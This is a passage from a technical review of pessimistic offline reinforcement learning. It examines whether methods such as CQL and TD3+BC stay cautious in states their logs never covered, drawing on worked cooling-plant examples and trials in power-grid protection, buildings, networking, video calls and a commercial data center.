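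An operator who wants a warning has to keep the ensemble or density model running alongside the policy, choose a threshold, and decide what happens above it. These tools are better suited to live use than to long imagined runs, because new measurements arrive at every step and the model only has to predict one step ahead. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, one-step disagreement separated the worst quarter of predictions from the rest fairly well. Given one prediction from each group, disagreement was higher for the worse one 80% of the time. Density models can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because a flexible autoencoder may reconstruct them accurately, as *OOD-RL-Bench* notes. The five networks that all predicted 44°F water would give no warning when the chiller failed. The operator could detect that error only by comparing their prediction with the next measured temperature.

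## Does pessimism restrain a controller in states the logs never reached?

Pessimistic training steers a controller away from untried setpoints in the states that the example plant's log contains, such as mild afternoons. The controller must also set a water temperature in states outside the log, such as a 104°F afternoon with one chiller out of service, and nothing in the training ensures that the same caution applies there.

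### Why the caution may not carry over

CQL raises and lowers Q-values only at logged states, and its lower bounds cover the same states. Behavior constraints are also limited to logged states, because an unvisited state has no logged action for the policy to stay close to. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges the consequence: "the policy may suffer from state distribution shift at test time."

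In states the log doesn't cover, both Q-values and actions depend on how the networks generalize. *Dealing with the Unknown* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a learner has no reward information for unvisited states, which makes it impossible to bound the error there. The Q-network still returns a value for every setpoint, using weights fitted to other conditions.

The controller also has no way to withhold a setpoint. A typical policy network maps every input to the permitted range, so even a reading from a broken sensor produces a setpoint between 40 and 52°F.

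Finally, a heat wave or a failed pump can put a plant in a new state whatever the controller does.

If this is right, pessimism gives no assurance about what a controller does in an unvisited state. The controller may still act well there, because the networks may generalize well and pessimism at logged states may even help. Two small examples show how the controller can act badly.

### When every action has zero records

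Suppose a learner estimates that three setpoints have values of 10, 12 and 14, and subtracts a penalty of $10/\sqrt{n+1}$ from the estimate for a setpoint with $n$ records. The table applies these estimates to an unvisited state and to the logged state from the earlier example, where the operator chose 44°F 360 times and 48°F 40 times.

| Setpoint | Estimate | Records in logged state | Score in logged state | Records in unvisited state | Score in unvisited state |
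|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44°F | 10 | 360 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 48°F | 12 | 40 | 10.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 52°F | 14 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

In the logged state, the penalty rules out the untried 52°F as intended, and the learner picks 48°F. In the unvisited state, the penalty subtracts 10 from every setpoint's score, so the learner picks 52°F, as it would without pessimism. A heavier penalty wouldn't change that choice unless the algorithm raises negative scores to zero, as the pessimistic value iteration of Jin and colleagues does. In that case, a penalty above 14 would leave all three setpoints tied at zero, and the choice would depend on how the software breaks ties.

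The low scores don't discourage the policy from entering the state either, because unvisited states never appear in a backup.

### A preference that grows with the heat

Neural networks don't count records. They extend trends, and a trend can point the wrong way even when the log contains every action. Suppose a plant can run at low or high cooling, and its log covers outdoor temperatures of 15°C (59°F) and 30°C (86°F). Both settings keep the rooms comfortable at those temperatures. Low cooling is better because it uses less energy, and it saves more on warmer days. In the log, its advantage in Q-value is 2 at 15°C and 5 at 30°C. A linear model fits both figures exactly, and at 42°C (108°F) it predicts an advantage of

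$$2 + \frac{5-2}{30-15}\,(42-15) = 7.4.$$

The predicted advantage is largest on the day when low cooling can't keep up with the heat.

CQL's penalty changes the two logged figures, which changes the line. Suppose the policy always picks low cooling, and the operators picked it in a share $b$ of the records at a given temperature. The exact update then reduces low cooling's advantage at that temperature by $\alpha/b$. The table shows the result with $\alpha = 0.1$ for three groups of operators with different habits.

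| How often operators chose low cooling | Advantage at 15°C | Advantage at 30°C | Predicted at 42°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no penalty) | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 50% at both temperatures | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 90% at 15°C, 10% at 30°C | 1.9 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 10% at 15°C, 90% at 30°C | 1.0 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

With an even split, the penalty lowers the whole line by the same amount. A penalty large enough to reverse the preference at 42°C would first reverse it at 15 and 30°C, where low cooling is right. Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear features grows with distance from the data, but with an even split it grows equally for both settings, so it doesn't change their order either.

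In the last row, pessimism makes the mistake at 42°C worse, because the penalty is heaviest at 15°C and the line becomes steeper. In the third row, pessimism helps: with $\alpha = 0.45$, that log gives 1.5, 0.5 and −0.3, so the controller would correctly switch to high cooling at 42°C. Operators who cool harder on warm days would produce a similar log, so pessimism may well help in many plants. But that benefit comes from the operators' habits at 15 and 30°C, since the log has no information about 42°C.

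The example is less artificial than it looks. Networks with ReLU activations also become linear far from their training data.

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) demonstrated a similar effect with a simulated two-jointed arm. The arm's shoulder sits on a circle and its hand has to reach the center, so the problem is the same for every shoulder position, apart from a rotation. The researchers trained networks to reproduce pessimistic Q-values for four shoulder positions, then tested the networks on positions all around the circle. In one version, the pessimism followed the same pattern in all four training positions, and in the other, the pattern broke the symmetry between them. The table gives the average test return, where 1 is about the best possible.

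| Largest reduction in Q-value | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern in every position | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Pattern that breaks the symmetry | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

With a reduction of 1, both networks scored a perfect 1.0 in the four training positions, so testing only there would not have shown a difference between them. Elsewhere on the circle, one scored 0.99 and the other 0.68.

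Weltevrede and colleagues also prove, for infinitely wide networks, that pessimism of any size can leave generalization intact if the pessimism respects the symmetry, while much milder pessimism that breaks the symmetry can do worse. In offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on what the log covers, so the designer doesn't choose it. When they trained IQL on expert data from a single shoulder position, it averaged only 0.49 in tests. These results come from one simple task with an exact symmetry, which a cooling plant lacks. Still, they suggest that tuning $\alpha$ up or down is the wrong way to prepare a controller for new conditions.

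### Staying where the data are

A cautious controller may rarely need to cope with new states, because it avoids actions that lead to them. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its actions and the operators' is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the divergence between the states they visit is at most of the order of $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The reasoning is sound, but the guarantee is loose, since at a discount factor of 0.99 this expression equals 10,000 times $\epsilon$.

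Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) make a much stronger case in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained offline learners on robot data with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. Online learners would have learned nothing useful from such rewards. But on Hopper, the offline policies often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer, although they were not rewarded for doing so.

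This happens because pessimism assigns low values to whatever lies outside the log, so the highest-scoring policy is one that can stay in logged states indefinitely. In a small grid world from the same paper, an agent has to reach a key without touching lava. The recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there, so the longest recordings ended at the key. Plain imitation failed, but a pessimistic learner reached the key under all three false rewards because it could continue longest there without running out of data.

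Li, Misra and colleagues call this incentive a "survival instinct", and it accounts for consequences further in the future than a behavior constraint does. Suppose operators take over by hand whenever a plant's water gets too warm, and the log omits those periods. A policy that copies the logged actions can drift toward the temperature where the records stop, because each step on the way is common in the log. A sufficiently pessimistic learner would avoid the whole path. Their proof covers several algorithms, including MOPO and MOReL, and they observed similar behavior in experiments with CQL and IQL.

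The proof assumes that the log covers every state-action pair the best policy would visit, which guarantees that at least one policy can stay within the log indefinitely. In a heat wave worse than any on record, even the best policy would leave the logged states, so the theorem no longer applies. The incentive can therefore keep a controller from causing new states, such as a chiller trip after a sudden change of setpoint, but it can't prevent new states caused by the weather. Once the plant is in an unvisited state, the log doesn't show which actions lead back.

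The incentive also depends on what the log contains. The researchers warn that in practice a log's bias may conflict with what its user wants, and then even the correct reward would not produce the right behavior. If a plant's records stop during maintenance but continue through years of wasteful operation, a learner that tries to stay within them has an incentive to avoid whatever leads to maintenance.

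Model-based methods extend pessimism somewhat further because they also apply penalties in states that the model simulates, but their short simulated runs are unlikely to reach a record heat wave or a breakdown.

### How far sensible generalization goes

Neural networks often generalize well to new states. The controller that Gao, Wang and colleagues trained for a small distribution network kept its costs low in configurations absent from its log. *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (2025) argues that Q-networks can generalize safely within the *convex hull* of the data and a little beyond it. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of logged points. If a log contains points at 15°C and 30°C, 22°C is inside the hull and 42°C is well outside.

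A state with more than one reading can be outside the hull even if every reading is within its usual range. Suppose the log contains mild days with one chiller running, mild days with two, and hot days with two. On a plot of temperature against the number of chillers, these are three corners of a rectangle, and their hull is a triangle. The fourth corner, a hot day with one chiller, is outside it.

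In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) tested CQL on such a case. In their driving simulator, a car must get through a roundabout shared with four other vehicles. In training, those vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles. The test mixed the two, which training never did. The cars drove about six times as fast as the bicycles, so the controlled car had to deal with both kinds of behavior at once.

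CQL gave similar Q-values to the mixed traffic and the familiar traffic, which is direct evidence against the idea that a conservative Q-network automatically assigns low values to unfamiliar states. An operator watching the Q-values would have had no warning that the traffic had changed. A method that imitated successful drives and used no Q-values had roughly half as many crashes as CQL in the mixed traffic, which suggests that unreliable values were part of the problem. Duan and colleagues say that more data from the same training conditions wouldn't help, since mixed traffic never occurs in them. The evidence on Q-values comes from one simulated roundabout, and CQL may behave differently elsewhere.

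### Where trained policies go wrong

Park and colleagues, whose comparison of ways to turn values into policies appeared earlier, also measured how much mistakes in new states matter. They used the squared distance between the policy's action $\pi(s)$ and an expert's action $\pi^*(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^2\big].$$

They computed this error for three distributions of states $d$. *Training error* uses the states the policy trained on. *Validation error* uses held-out states from the same dataset, which resemble the training states. *Evaluation error* uses the states the policy reaches when it runs.

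The team trained policies offline with IQL on six simulated tasks: two AntMaze mazes, a kitchen task for a robot arm, and three tasks in which a robotic hand had to twirl a pen, use a hammer or open a door. They then continued training each policy online and tracked which errors fell as it improved. In many of the tasks, only the evaluation error fell, while the training and validation errors often stayed completely flat. The evaluation error was also the best predictor of performance.

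They conclude that current offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as the data allow in familiar states, and that performance differs mainly because of how policies behave in new states, which very few methods explicitly control. IQL is a cautious method, but mistakes in new states still limited its policies' performance.

This evidence is limited because the new states arose as the robots moved around, and the simulators had no equivalent of a heat wave or a failed chiller. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the distance from an expert's action can also mislead, because two very different actions may be equally good. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, nevertheless cites their work when it describes generalization beyond the data as the main bottleneck for current offline methods.

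Another of their experiments shows that changing only how the state is represented can change a policy's behavior in new states. They trained two imitation policies to reach goals in a maze. One received the robot's position as ordinary coordinates, and the other received a reversible transformation of those coordinates, so both had the same information. The policies' training and validation errors were nearly identical, but one had a much lower evaluation error and performed much better. An engineer makes a similar choice when deciding whether to give a network raw temperatures or the differences between them. Neither the log nor the pessimism penalty shows which will work better on a day unlike any in the log.

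Poor generalization can also affect the Q-values. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that value estimates overgeneralized in several methods that learn to reach a requested goal, and it calls this a fundamental bottleneck. A controller may therefore misjudge a new state because of its Q-network, its policy network or both.

Switching to another kind of policy network may not help much. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) compared two methods trained on data from mediocre HalfCheetah policies by testing them on states from an expert's runs, which were mostly outside the training data. The squared errors were 0.458 and 0.462. With training-history data, they were 0.560 and 0.582. These gaps are only about 1% and 4%, though the paper presents the lower figures as better generalization.

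A test resembles an outside event more closely when the robot starts in a state that its own policy did not cause. *RAD* (2025) ran such a test by training on one dataset and taking the starting states from a random policy's data. Its method looks up good logged states to aim for, and it held up better than the alternatives tested. These targets give the controller a way back to familiar conditions, which ordinary pessimism doesn't provide.

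Broader data also help. Park and colleagues trained IQL on data from experts whose actions contained different amounts of random noise, on one maze task and the pen task. Performance generally improved with more noise, even though the noisier actions were worse, because the data covered more states. They recommend putting coverage ahead of action quality when collecting data, especially around the states that a good policy is likely to visit. For a plant, this strengthens the case for varying setpoints while the old rules are still in use. However, varying setpoints doesn't change the weather, so the log of a mild summer will still contain no 104°F days.

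### Tripping lines on a power grid

A protective relay monitors voltage and current on a power line and opens circuit breakers when it detects a fault. It must open them within milliseconds of a fault, but not during harmless disturbances such as routine switching. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection*, Oelhaf, Luce and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for this task with CQL.

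The data are simulated recordings from a medium-voltage network with 14 buses and 15 line segments. Each lasts half a second, with 9,600 readings per second and an event after a tenth of a second. At every reading, the controller either waits or trips one of the 15 segments. Of the 4,507 recordings, 4,353 contain a fault and 154 contain a harmless event. The team held back 214 faults and 11 harmless events for testing.

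The controller receives a reward of 5 for a correct trip and for each step it waits after a harmless event. It receives 0 for waiting before an event or during a fault, and a penalty of 100 for tripping the wrong line or tripping when there is no fault. The team added artificial examples of wrong-line trips to the training data, but the data contained no trips before an event or during a harmless one, so the penalty for those trips had no effect. The controller's predictions were identical when the team changed that penalty from 100 to 10 or 200.

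With $\alpha = 0.5$, the controller's first trip was correct in 210 of the 214 faults (98.13%), with a median delay of one reading. It also tripped a line in 8 of the 11 harmless events. The researchers judged each recording by the first trip because later decisions can't undo that trip.

The per-step error rate understated the problem. The controller tripped wrongly in only 2.05% of the steps where it should have waited, but about three quarters of those waiting steps came from the moments before a fault, when it never tripped. In the harmless recordings, it tripped wrongly in roughly 8% of steps, and a single wrong trip is enough to cut off customers.

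A larger CQL weight brought no steady gain in security.

| $\alpha$ | Correct first trip (of 214 faults) | Wrong line | No trip | False trips (of 11 harmless events) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 197 | 15 | 2 | 6 |

The controller trained with the smallest weight had the fewest false trips, but it also missed the most faults and responded more slowly, so it may simply have been less likely to trip, whether or not there was a fault. The differences could also be due to chance. With only 11 events, the 95% confidence interval for the false-trip rate runs from 15% to 65% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and from 43% to 90% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Oelhaf and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed. They had no run with $\alpha = 0$, so the study can't show whether CQL reduced false trips compared with ordinary Q-learning. The recordings are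 also static, so a trip doesn't change the readings that follow, whereas on a real grid it would.

By the definitions used so far, a false trip here is an untried action, because the log contains harmless events but records only waiting in response to them. CQL's penalty is designed for this case.

The more likely cause is that these states are rare. Only 143 harmless events remained for training and monitoring, about 13 for each of the 11 kinds. They made up 3% of the recordings, so they had little influence on the average error that training minimizes. In nearly every other disturbance in the log, tripping was the right response.

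The rewards also suggest that rarity explains the errors. At the study's usual discount factor of 0.95, waiting through a harmless event is worth up to 100 in total, while a correct trip earns a single reward of 5. If the network had recognized the new events as harmless, it should have valued waiting far above tripping. It probably gave them values close to those it had learned for faults. The controller also did worse on rare faults. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it handled all 193 ordinary short circuits correctly, but only 11 of 13 high-impedance faults, which draw little current, and 6 of 8 incipient faults, which are still developing.

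Replaying the harmless events from the training data would help settle the question. If the controller waits through those events but trips during new ones, the penalty worked in the logged states but failed to carry over to similar ones. If it trips during both, the penalty was too weak or the network too poorly fitted, even in the logged states, where CQL applies the penalty directly. The published results cover only the held-out recordings.

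Either way, the test was easier than one in an unvisited state would be, because the log contained examples of all 11 kinds of harmless event. Training would have applied no penalty to tripping in response to a kind missing from the log.

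## Trials on buildings, data centers and networks

The evidence a trial provides about pessimism depends heavily on what produced its logs. If a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulator produced them, they contain many good decisions, and a learner that only matches that agent will outperform a building's old rules. Most operators have logs from the old rules, which are harder to learn from. A fair evaluation therefore compares the learned controller with whatever produced the log. Trials also differ in whether they tested the controller in conditions missing from the log, and few did so deliberately.

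### Simulated buildings

*Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* compared three pessimistic methods (CQL, BCQ and TD3+BC) with two ordinary ones (TD3 and soft actor-critic) on two simulated buildings, a 13-zone Greek building of homes and offices and a two-zone data center. The data were logs from agents trained in the simulator with ordinary algorithms such as soft actor-critic. One log covered an agent's entire training, which lasted three million steps and had noise in every action. The other covered three million steps of an already trained agent running the building, with noise in 10% of the steps.

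On the full training record, all five methods eventually controlled the buildings well, although the pessimistic ones learned faster. On the trained agent's log, the two ordinary methods did much worse, while the pessimistic ones still did well and CQL usually did best. The simulated hopping robot had failed even with a full training record, so random noise seems to give good data coverage more easily for these buildings than for a robot that can fall over.

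The researchers then trained CQL on expert logs with different amounts of noise. In the data center, CQL did best with mild noise in 20% of steps or the strongest noise in 5%. In the Greek building, it still did well with noise in 30% to 50% of steps. Cutting the log from a million rows to 100,000 made little difference. At the data center's six decisions per hour, 100,000 rows is about two years of operation. Many operators have a log that long, but it rarely comes from an expert with noise added deliberately.

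The study's headline figures are up to 12.1% less power and up to 28.5 percentage points fewer temperature violations than a rule-based controller. Both match results for agents trained online in the simulator, and the paper describes CQL's results only as similar. The two figures come from different buildings, and in the data center, where violations fell from 30.9% to 2.4%, power use rose by 5%. None of the logs came from the rule-based controller, so the study doesn't show whether CQL could have learned from that controller's records to outperform it. In the noise experiments, the researchers used the simulator to test the agent at every stage of training and reported the best result, which an operator with only a log can't do.

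The tests took their weather from places not used in training. Training for the data center used weather from Chicago, San Francisco, northern Virginia and Tampa, and the test used Hong Kong. Hong Kong was probably close to Tampa in the conditions that affect control, so the test may not have gone far outside the logs. Under the rule-based controller, the data center drew 135.4 kW in Tampa and 136.8 kW in Hong Kong, with similar rates of violation.

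In *B2RL*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2022) published logs for a simulated five-zone building in hot, mixed and cool climates, with a deterministic and a stochastic version of each. Reinforcement learning agents again generated these logs. The table averages scores over the six versions, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100.

| Agent that made the log | CQL | TD3+BC | BCQ | Imitation |
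|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 99.9 | 88.0 | −51.3 | −50.6 |
| Half-trained | 60.3 | −8.8 | 24.2 | −45.6 |
| Random | −0.1 | −22.7 | −22.2 | 8.2 |

CQL had the best score on 12 of the 18 individual logs, BCQ on four, and TD3+BC and imitation on one each. All four of BCQ's wins came in deterministic versions of the building, the case its theorem covers, though four is a small sample. Individual scores also varied widely around the averages. On random logs, CQL scored 94 in one version of the building and −97 in another.

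An accurate copy of an expert should score close to 100, so an imitation score of −51 suggests that the copying went wrong. Liu and colleagues used a variational autoencoder for imitation, and BCQ proposes its actions with the same kind of network. BCQ's poor results on expert logs may therefore come from a badly fitted autoencoder, which would make them weak evidence about behavior constraints.

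CQL matched the expert but had almost no room to improve on it, so the half-trained agent is a better test. If that agent's score corresponds to about 50 on this scale, CQL beat it in four of six versions.

### Benchmarks closer to industrial practice

In NeoRL-2, a set of seven simulated tasks, Gao and colleagues deliberately made the logs narrow. For most tasks, they saved an agent's policy after each round of training, ranked the saved policies, and picked one from the middle. They ran this policy without random variation in its actions to collect up to 100,000 rows. For one task they used a PID controller, the standard industrial feedback loop, which adjusts a setting based on the current error, the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. The table compares the source of each log with four of the nine methods tested.

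| Task | Source of the log | Imitation | TD3+BC | CQL | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 81.1 | −26.3 |
| Blood glucose control | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 11.0 | 34.6 |
| Rocket landing in wind | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.3 | −27.7 |
| Hopping with varying friction | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 33.0 | 32.5 |
| Two masses on springs (PID log) | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
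| Fusion reactor | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 55.9 | −11.6 |
| Running within safety limits | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 23.7 |

TD3+BC beat its source in six of the seven tasks, but by more than 5 points in only two. None of the nine methods gained 5 points in more than half of the tasks. Even these figures overstate the methods' performance, because Gao and colleagues chose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator.

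The pipeline is the task most like infrastructure. The controller opens and closes a gate at one end of a 100-meter pipe to meet a changing target for the flow at the other end, so each action takes effect after a delay. TD3+BC gained almost 13 points on this task, but the standard error over three runs was 7.5, so the true gain could be much smaller.

In the fusion task, imitation improved on the policy it copied by 6.5 points, while CQL gained 7.1, so most of CQL's gain didn't require learning values. A fitted network may smooth out some of that policy's abrupt moves.

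Two kinds of pessimism gave different results on the glucose task. Meals and medication act slowly, so the outcome depends on more than the current reading and dose. CQL scored 11, far below its source's 73.9, while TD3+BC and imitation stayed level with the source. The delays plausibly corrupted the value estimates. TD3+BC's penalty still tied the policy to the logged doses, whereas CQL relied on the estimates.

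In the last task, a robot has to run fast, and breaking a safety limit ends the run with a large negative score. No method beat the source. Imitation, CQL and TD3+BC scored 2 to 5 points below it, but MOPO scored 50 points below it, and RAMBO, another model-based method, scored −422. A model trained only on permitted behavior has no examples of what happens beyond the limit.

*NetworkGym* (Haider, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used logs from hand-written rules, which are closer to what an operator has. Its simulator has four phones that can use Wi-Fi and a cellular (LTE) connection at once. Every tenth of a second, the controller decides what share of each phone's traffic goes over Wi-Fi, and the reward favors high throughput and short delays. Three rules each produced a log of 640,000 steps. The capacity rule sends everything over the link with more capacity, which was Wi-Fi more than 99% of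 the time. The delay rule gradually moves traffic away from a link with long delays or lost packets. The utility rule weighs throughput against delay and swings back and forth between the links.

| Method | Capacity rule's log | Delay rule's log | Utility rule's log | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 0.747 | 0.555 | 0.949 | 0.750 |
| Imitation | 0.751 | 0.433 | 0.946 | 0.710 |
| CQL | 0.998 | 0.381 | 0.957 | 0.779 |
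| Implicit Q-learning | 0.749 | 0.846 | 0.948 | 0.848 |
| TD3+BC | 0.778 | 0.906 | 0.863 | 0.849 |
| PTD3 | 0.746 | 1.013 | 1.079 | 0.946 |

Of seven standard methods, only implicit Q-learning and TD3+BC clearly beat the rules' average, and neither average reached the best rule's score. Both methods beat the rules' average only when the researchers turned off the usual rescaling of sensor readings. With rescaling, TD3+BC's average fell to 0.511, and CQL scored 0.749 on every log, almost exactly the capacity rule's score, so CQL had probably learned to send everything over Wi-Fi. Rescaling may have hurt performance because it divides each reading by its spread in the log. If a reading barely varied there, a small change during operation becomes a very large input, even though the state is close to those in the log.

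PTD3, the team's method, penalizes an action according to how uncertain its Q-value is, instead of how far it is from the logged action as in TD3+BC. It estimates this uncertainty with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how tightly the logged pairs determine each combination of the Q-network's weights. An action gets a large penalty if its value depends on weights that the log determines poorly. This penalty is close to the one Jin and colleagues use for linear features, adapted to a network. The matrix needs a row and a column for every weight, so the team had to use much smaller networks than TD3+BC does.

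PTD3's average score matched that of the best single rule, and PTD3 outperformed that rule on the rule's own log. But the right penalty weight depended on the log. Raising the weight from 10 to 100 improved PTD3's score on the utility rule's log from 1.083 to 1.226, but cut its score on the delay rule's log from 1.017 to 0.213.

Haider and colleagues also removed the Q-values from the policy's objective, so that the policy was trained only to choose actions with low uncertainty. On the utility rule's log, this version scored 1.252, far above the rule and about the same as the best agent trained online (1.214). On the other two logs, it did about as well as the rules. The utility rule swings back and forth, so the action best supported by its log may have been a steadier one. In that case, caution about untried actions would explain little of the improvement.

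In the tests, the phones started from new positions but moved as they had in training, back and forth along an 80-meter line, a pattern the team calls unrealistic. Adding a fifth phone would require retraining from scratch, because the neural networks have inputs for exactly four.

### Video calls

Video-call software has to keep adjusting how much data it sends, because sending too much freezes the picture and sending too little blurs it needlessly. Google Congestion Control (GCC), a widely used set of rules for this, often reacts late. In one example it took 3 seconds to slow down after the bandwidth dropped, and in another, 40 seconds to speed up after the bandwidth rose.

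In *Mowgli*, Agarwal, Pan and colleagues (2024) noticed that GCC's logs often contain the right decision at the wrong time. They built an idealized controller that knew the bandwidth in advance but could use only the sending rates in each GCC log. It raised video bitrates by 19% and cut freezes by 80%. GCC's slowness helps a learner because the log records several sending rates under similar conditions in the seconds after bandwidth drops. Logs from a building with a fixed setpoint do not contain this variety of actions.

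Mowgli's controller reads the last second of network measurements and picks a new sending rate for video about every 50 milliseconds. It is trained with soft actor-critic plus CQL's penalty, but it replaces the single Q-value with 128 points of a probability distribution over possible returns. A single Q-value is an average, so it hides how widely the results of the same sending rate can vary when the bandwidth suddenly changes or the video encoder misses its target.

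The team had no access to a commercial service, so they made the logs by running GCC on their own machines over bandwidth recorded from US broadband and Norwegian 3G networks. On held-out recordings from the same sources, Mowgli's bitrates were 15% to 39% higher than GCC's across the reported percentiles, and its freeze rate at the 90th percentile was 2.9% of the call, compared with 7.1% for GCC. A policy trained by imitation had a bitrate 14% lower than GCC's at the 90th percentile. A method that steers the policy toward high-value logged actions also did worse than GCC.

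To test the controller on networks unlike those in its training logs, the researchers trained a version on GCC logs from faster LTE and 5G networks and ran it on the broadband and 3G recordings. Its median bitrate was 46% lower than that of the version trained on matching logs, and its 75th-percentile freeze rate was 40 times as high. Calls at that percentile were frozen about 31% of the time, compared with 2.1% under GCC on the same networks. The controller may have kept sending more than the slower networks could carry, which would explain both changes.

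In this test, Mowgli did not mimic GCC where the logs lacked data, although Agarwal and colleagues write that it learns to. If it had, it would have frozen about as often as GCC. CQL's penalty can favor GCC's choices only in states where the log records them. This test is the most direct evidence in these trials that pessimism about actions doesn't carry over to new states, but it used only one pair of datasets. The team did not repeat the test without the penalty, so the penalty may have helped somewhat even in new states.

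The reverse mismatch did less harm. A controller trained on broadband and 3G logs lost only about 2% of its median bitrate on the faster networks. Training on both sets of logs prevented most of the damage on the slower networks, where the freeze rate was 1.0%, compared with 0.8% for the controller trained only on broadband and 3G logs.

Mowgli also ran on real cellular networks in four US cities. Trained on logs from Princeton and San Jose, it achieved higher bitrates than GCC in both cities. Its bitrates were also 2% to 21% higher than GCC's in New York and Nashville, which were not in the logs. Moving to a new city on the same kind of network is evidently a much smaller change than moving to a new kind of network. Freezes were too rare to show a difference between the two controllers, even with 120 runs of each per scenario.

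Khairy, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge*, released logs of 18,859 Microsoft Teams calls between test machines around the world. Six bandwidth estimators had controlled these calls. Seven teams entered models, and the three best were tested on 600 real calls over 12 days. The winner performed about as well as the best of the six original estimators, which is roughly what the theory of pessimism predicts for a log collected from several controllers. But the logs also record the quality of each call, so an operator could compare the six estimators without training a model.

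In the preliminary round, on emulated networks, one entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. It averaged 7.53 out of 10 over five kinds of network, almost the same as the best learned entry, which scored 7.54. A simple model the organizers trained with implicit Q-learning scored 7.62, and the entry trained with CQL came last at 6.51. Because GCC reacts slowly, Mowgli had more room to improve on it than these entrants had to improve on the best of six estimators.

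### A working data center

Zhan and colleagues ran the longest of these live trials, for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, in two server rooms of a commercial data center in China. Each room has 10 or 11 units that blow cooled air toward the servers, and the controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit. The five-minute logs came from PID controllers and covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other.

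The learning method starts from TD3+BC and adds a term based on physics. A network first compresses the state and action into shorter lists of numbers, $z_s$ and $z_a$. It is a graph network, whose connections follow the layout of the room, so each sensor's reading depends mainly on nearby sensors and cooling units. A forward model $f$ predicts how $z_s$ will change over the next step. A reverse model $g$ starts from the next state and predicts the change back. The two predictions should cancel, so training penalizes

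$$\ell_{\text{sym}}(z_s,z_a) = \big\|\, f(z_s,z_a) + g\big(z_s + f(z_s,z_a),\, z_a\big) \big\|^2.$$

Suppose $z_s$ is a single temperature and the forward model predicts that it will rise by 0.4°C. From the warmer state, the reverse model should predict a fall of 0.4°C. If it predicts a fall of only 0.1°C, the penalty is (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09.

Zhan and colleagues justify this term by time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics also hold when time runs backward. Heat spreading through a room doesn't reverse itself, but the formula requires only that two models of the same step agree. The policy then maximizes

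$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal B}\Big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell_{\text{sym}}(s,\pi(s))\Big],$$

where both $Q$ and the symmetry term use the compressed form of the state and action. The symmetry term discourages actions whose predicted effects are inconsistent, even if they are close to the logged ones. But training applies it only in logged states, and the two models can agree on a wrong prediction.

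The data center's operator required the team to introduce the controller in stages. The controller first ran four cooling units per room while PID controllers ran the rest, then six, and finally all of them. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a share of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID, 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned, 4 units, 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
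| Learned, 6 units, late September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Learned, all units, October–November | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The team reports savings of 14% to 21%. The highest figure is the least certain because it comes from comparing 24 hours in November with two daytime periods in May. The May comparisons are closer in time, and a longer test supports them. In that test, the learned controller ran four units in room B for two weeks in June, followed by two weeks of PID control. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load.

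The savings cover only the units in the server rooms. The controller slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have shifted some work to the chillers. Pump speed and water temperature stayed steady in two before-and-after checks, but the comparison doesn't include the chillers' electricity.

Luo and colleagues reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% in a trial in two commercial buildings. Their controller first learned from the logs of rule-based controllers, but it kept retraining on data from its own operation, so the savings can't be attributed entirely to offline learning. It also penalized actions on which its networks disagreed, and control could revert to the original rules.

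### What pessimism contributed

Mowgli is the only live system here whose designers also tested it without pessimism. Removing CQL's penalty multiplied the 90th-percentile freeze rate by 11.3, to about a third of the call. That is far worse than GCC, which produced the logs, so the penalty made Mowgli useful rather than harmful. Even with the penalty, however, Mowgli froze for almost a third of the call at the 75th percentile on networks missing from its logs.

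Other parts of the system also helped prevent freezes, which rose roughly tenfold without the distribution of returns and threefold when the controller could no longer read its own previous action. Raising the penalty's weight, $\alpha$, made the controller more pessimistic. Two larger values cut freezes by about 57% but lowered bitrates by 35% and 72%, which greatly reduced picture quality. A smaller value raised freezes by 80% and bitrate by only 7%.

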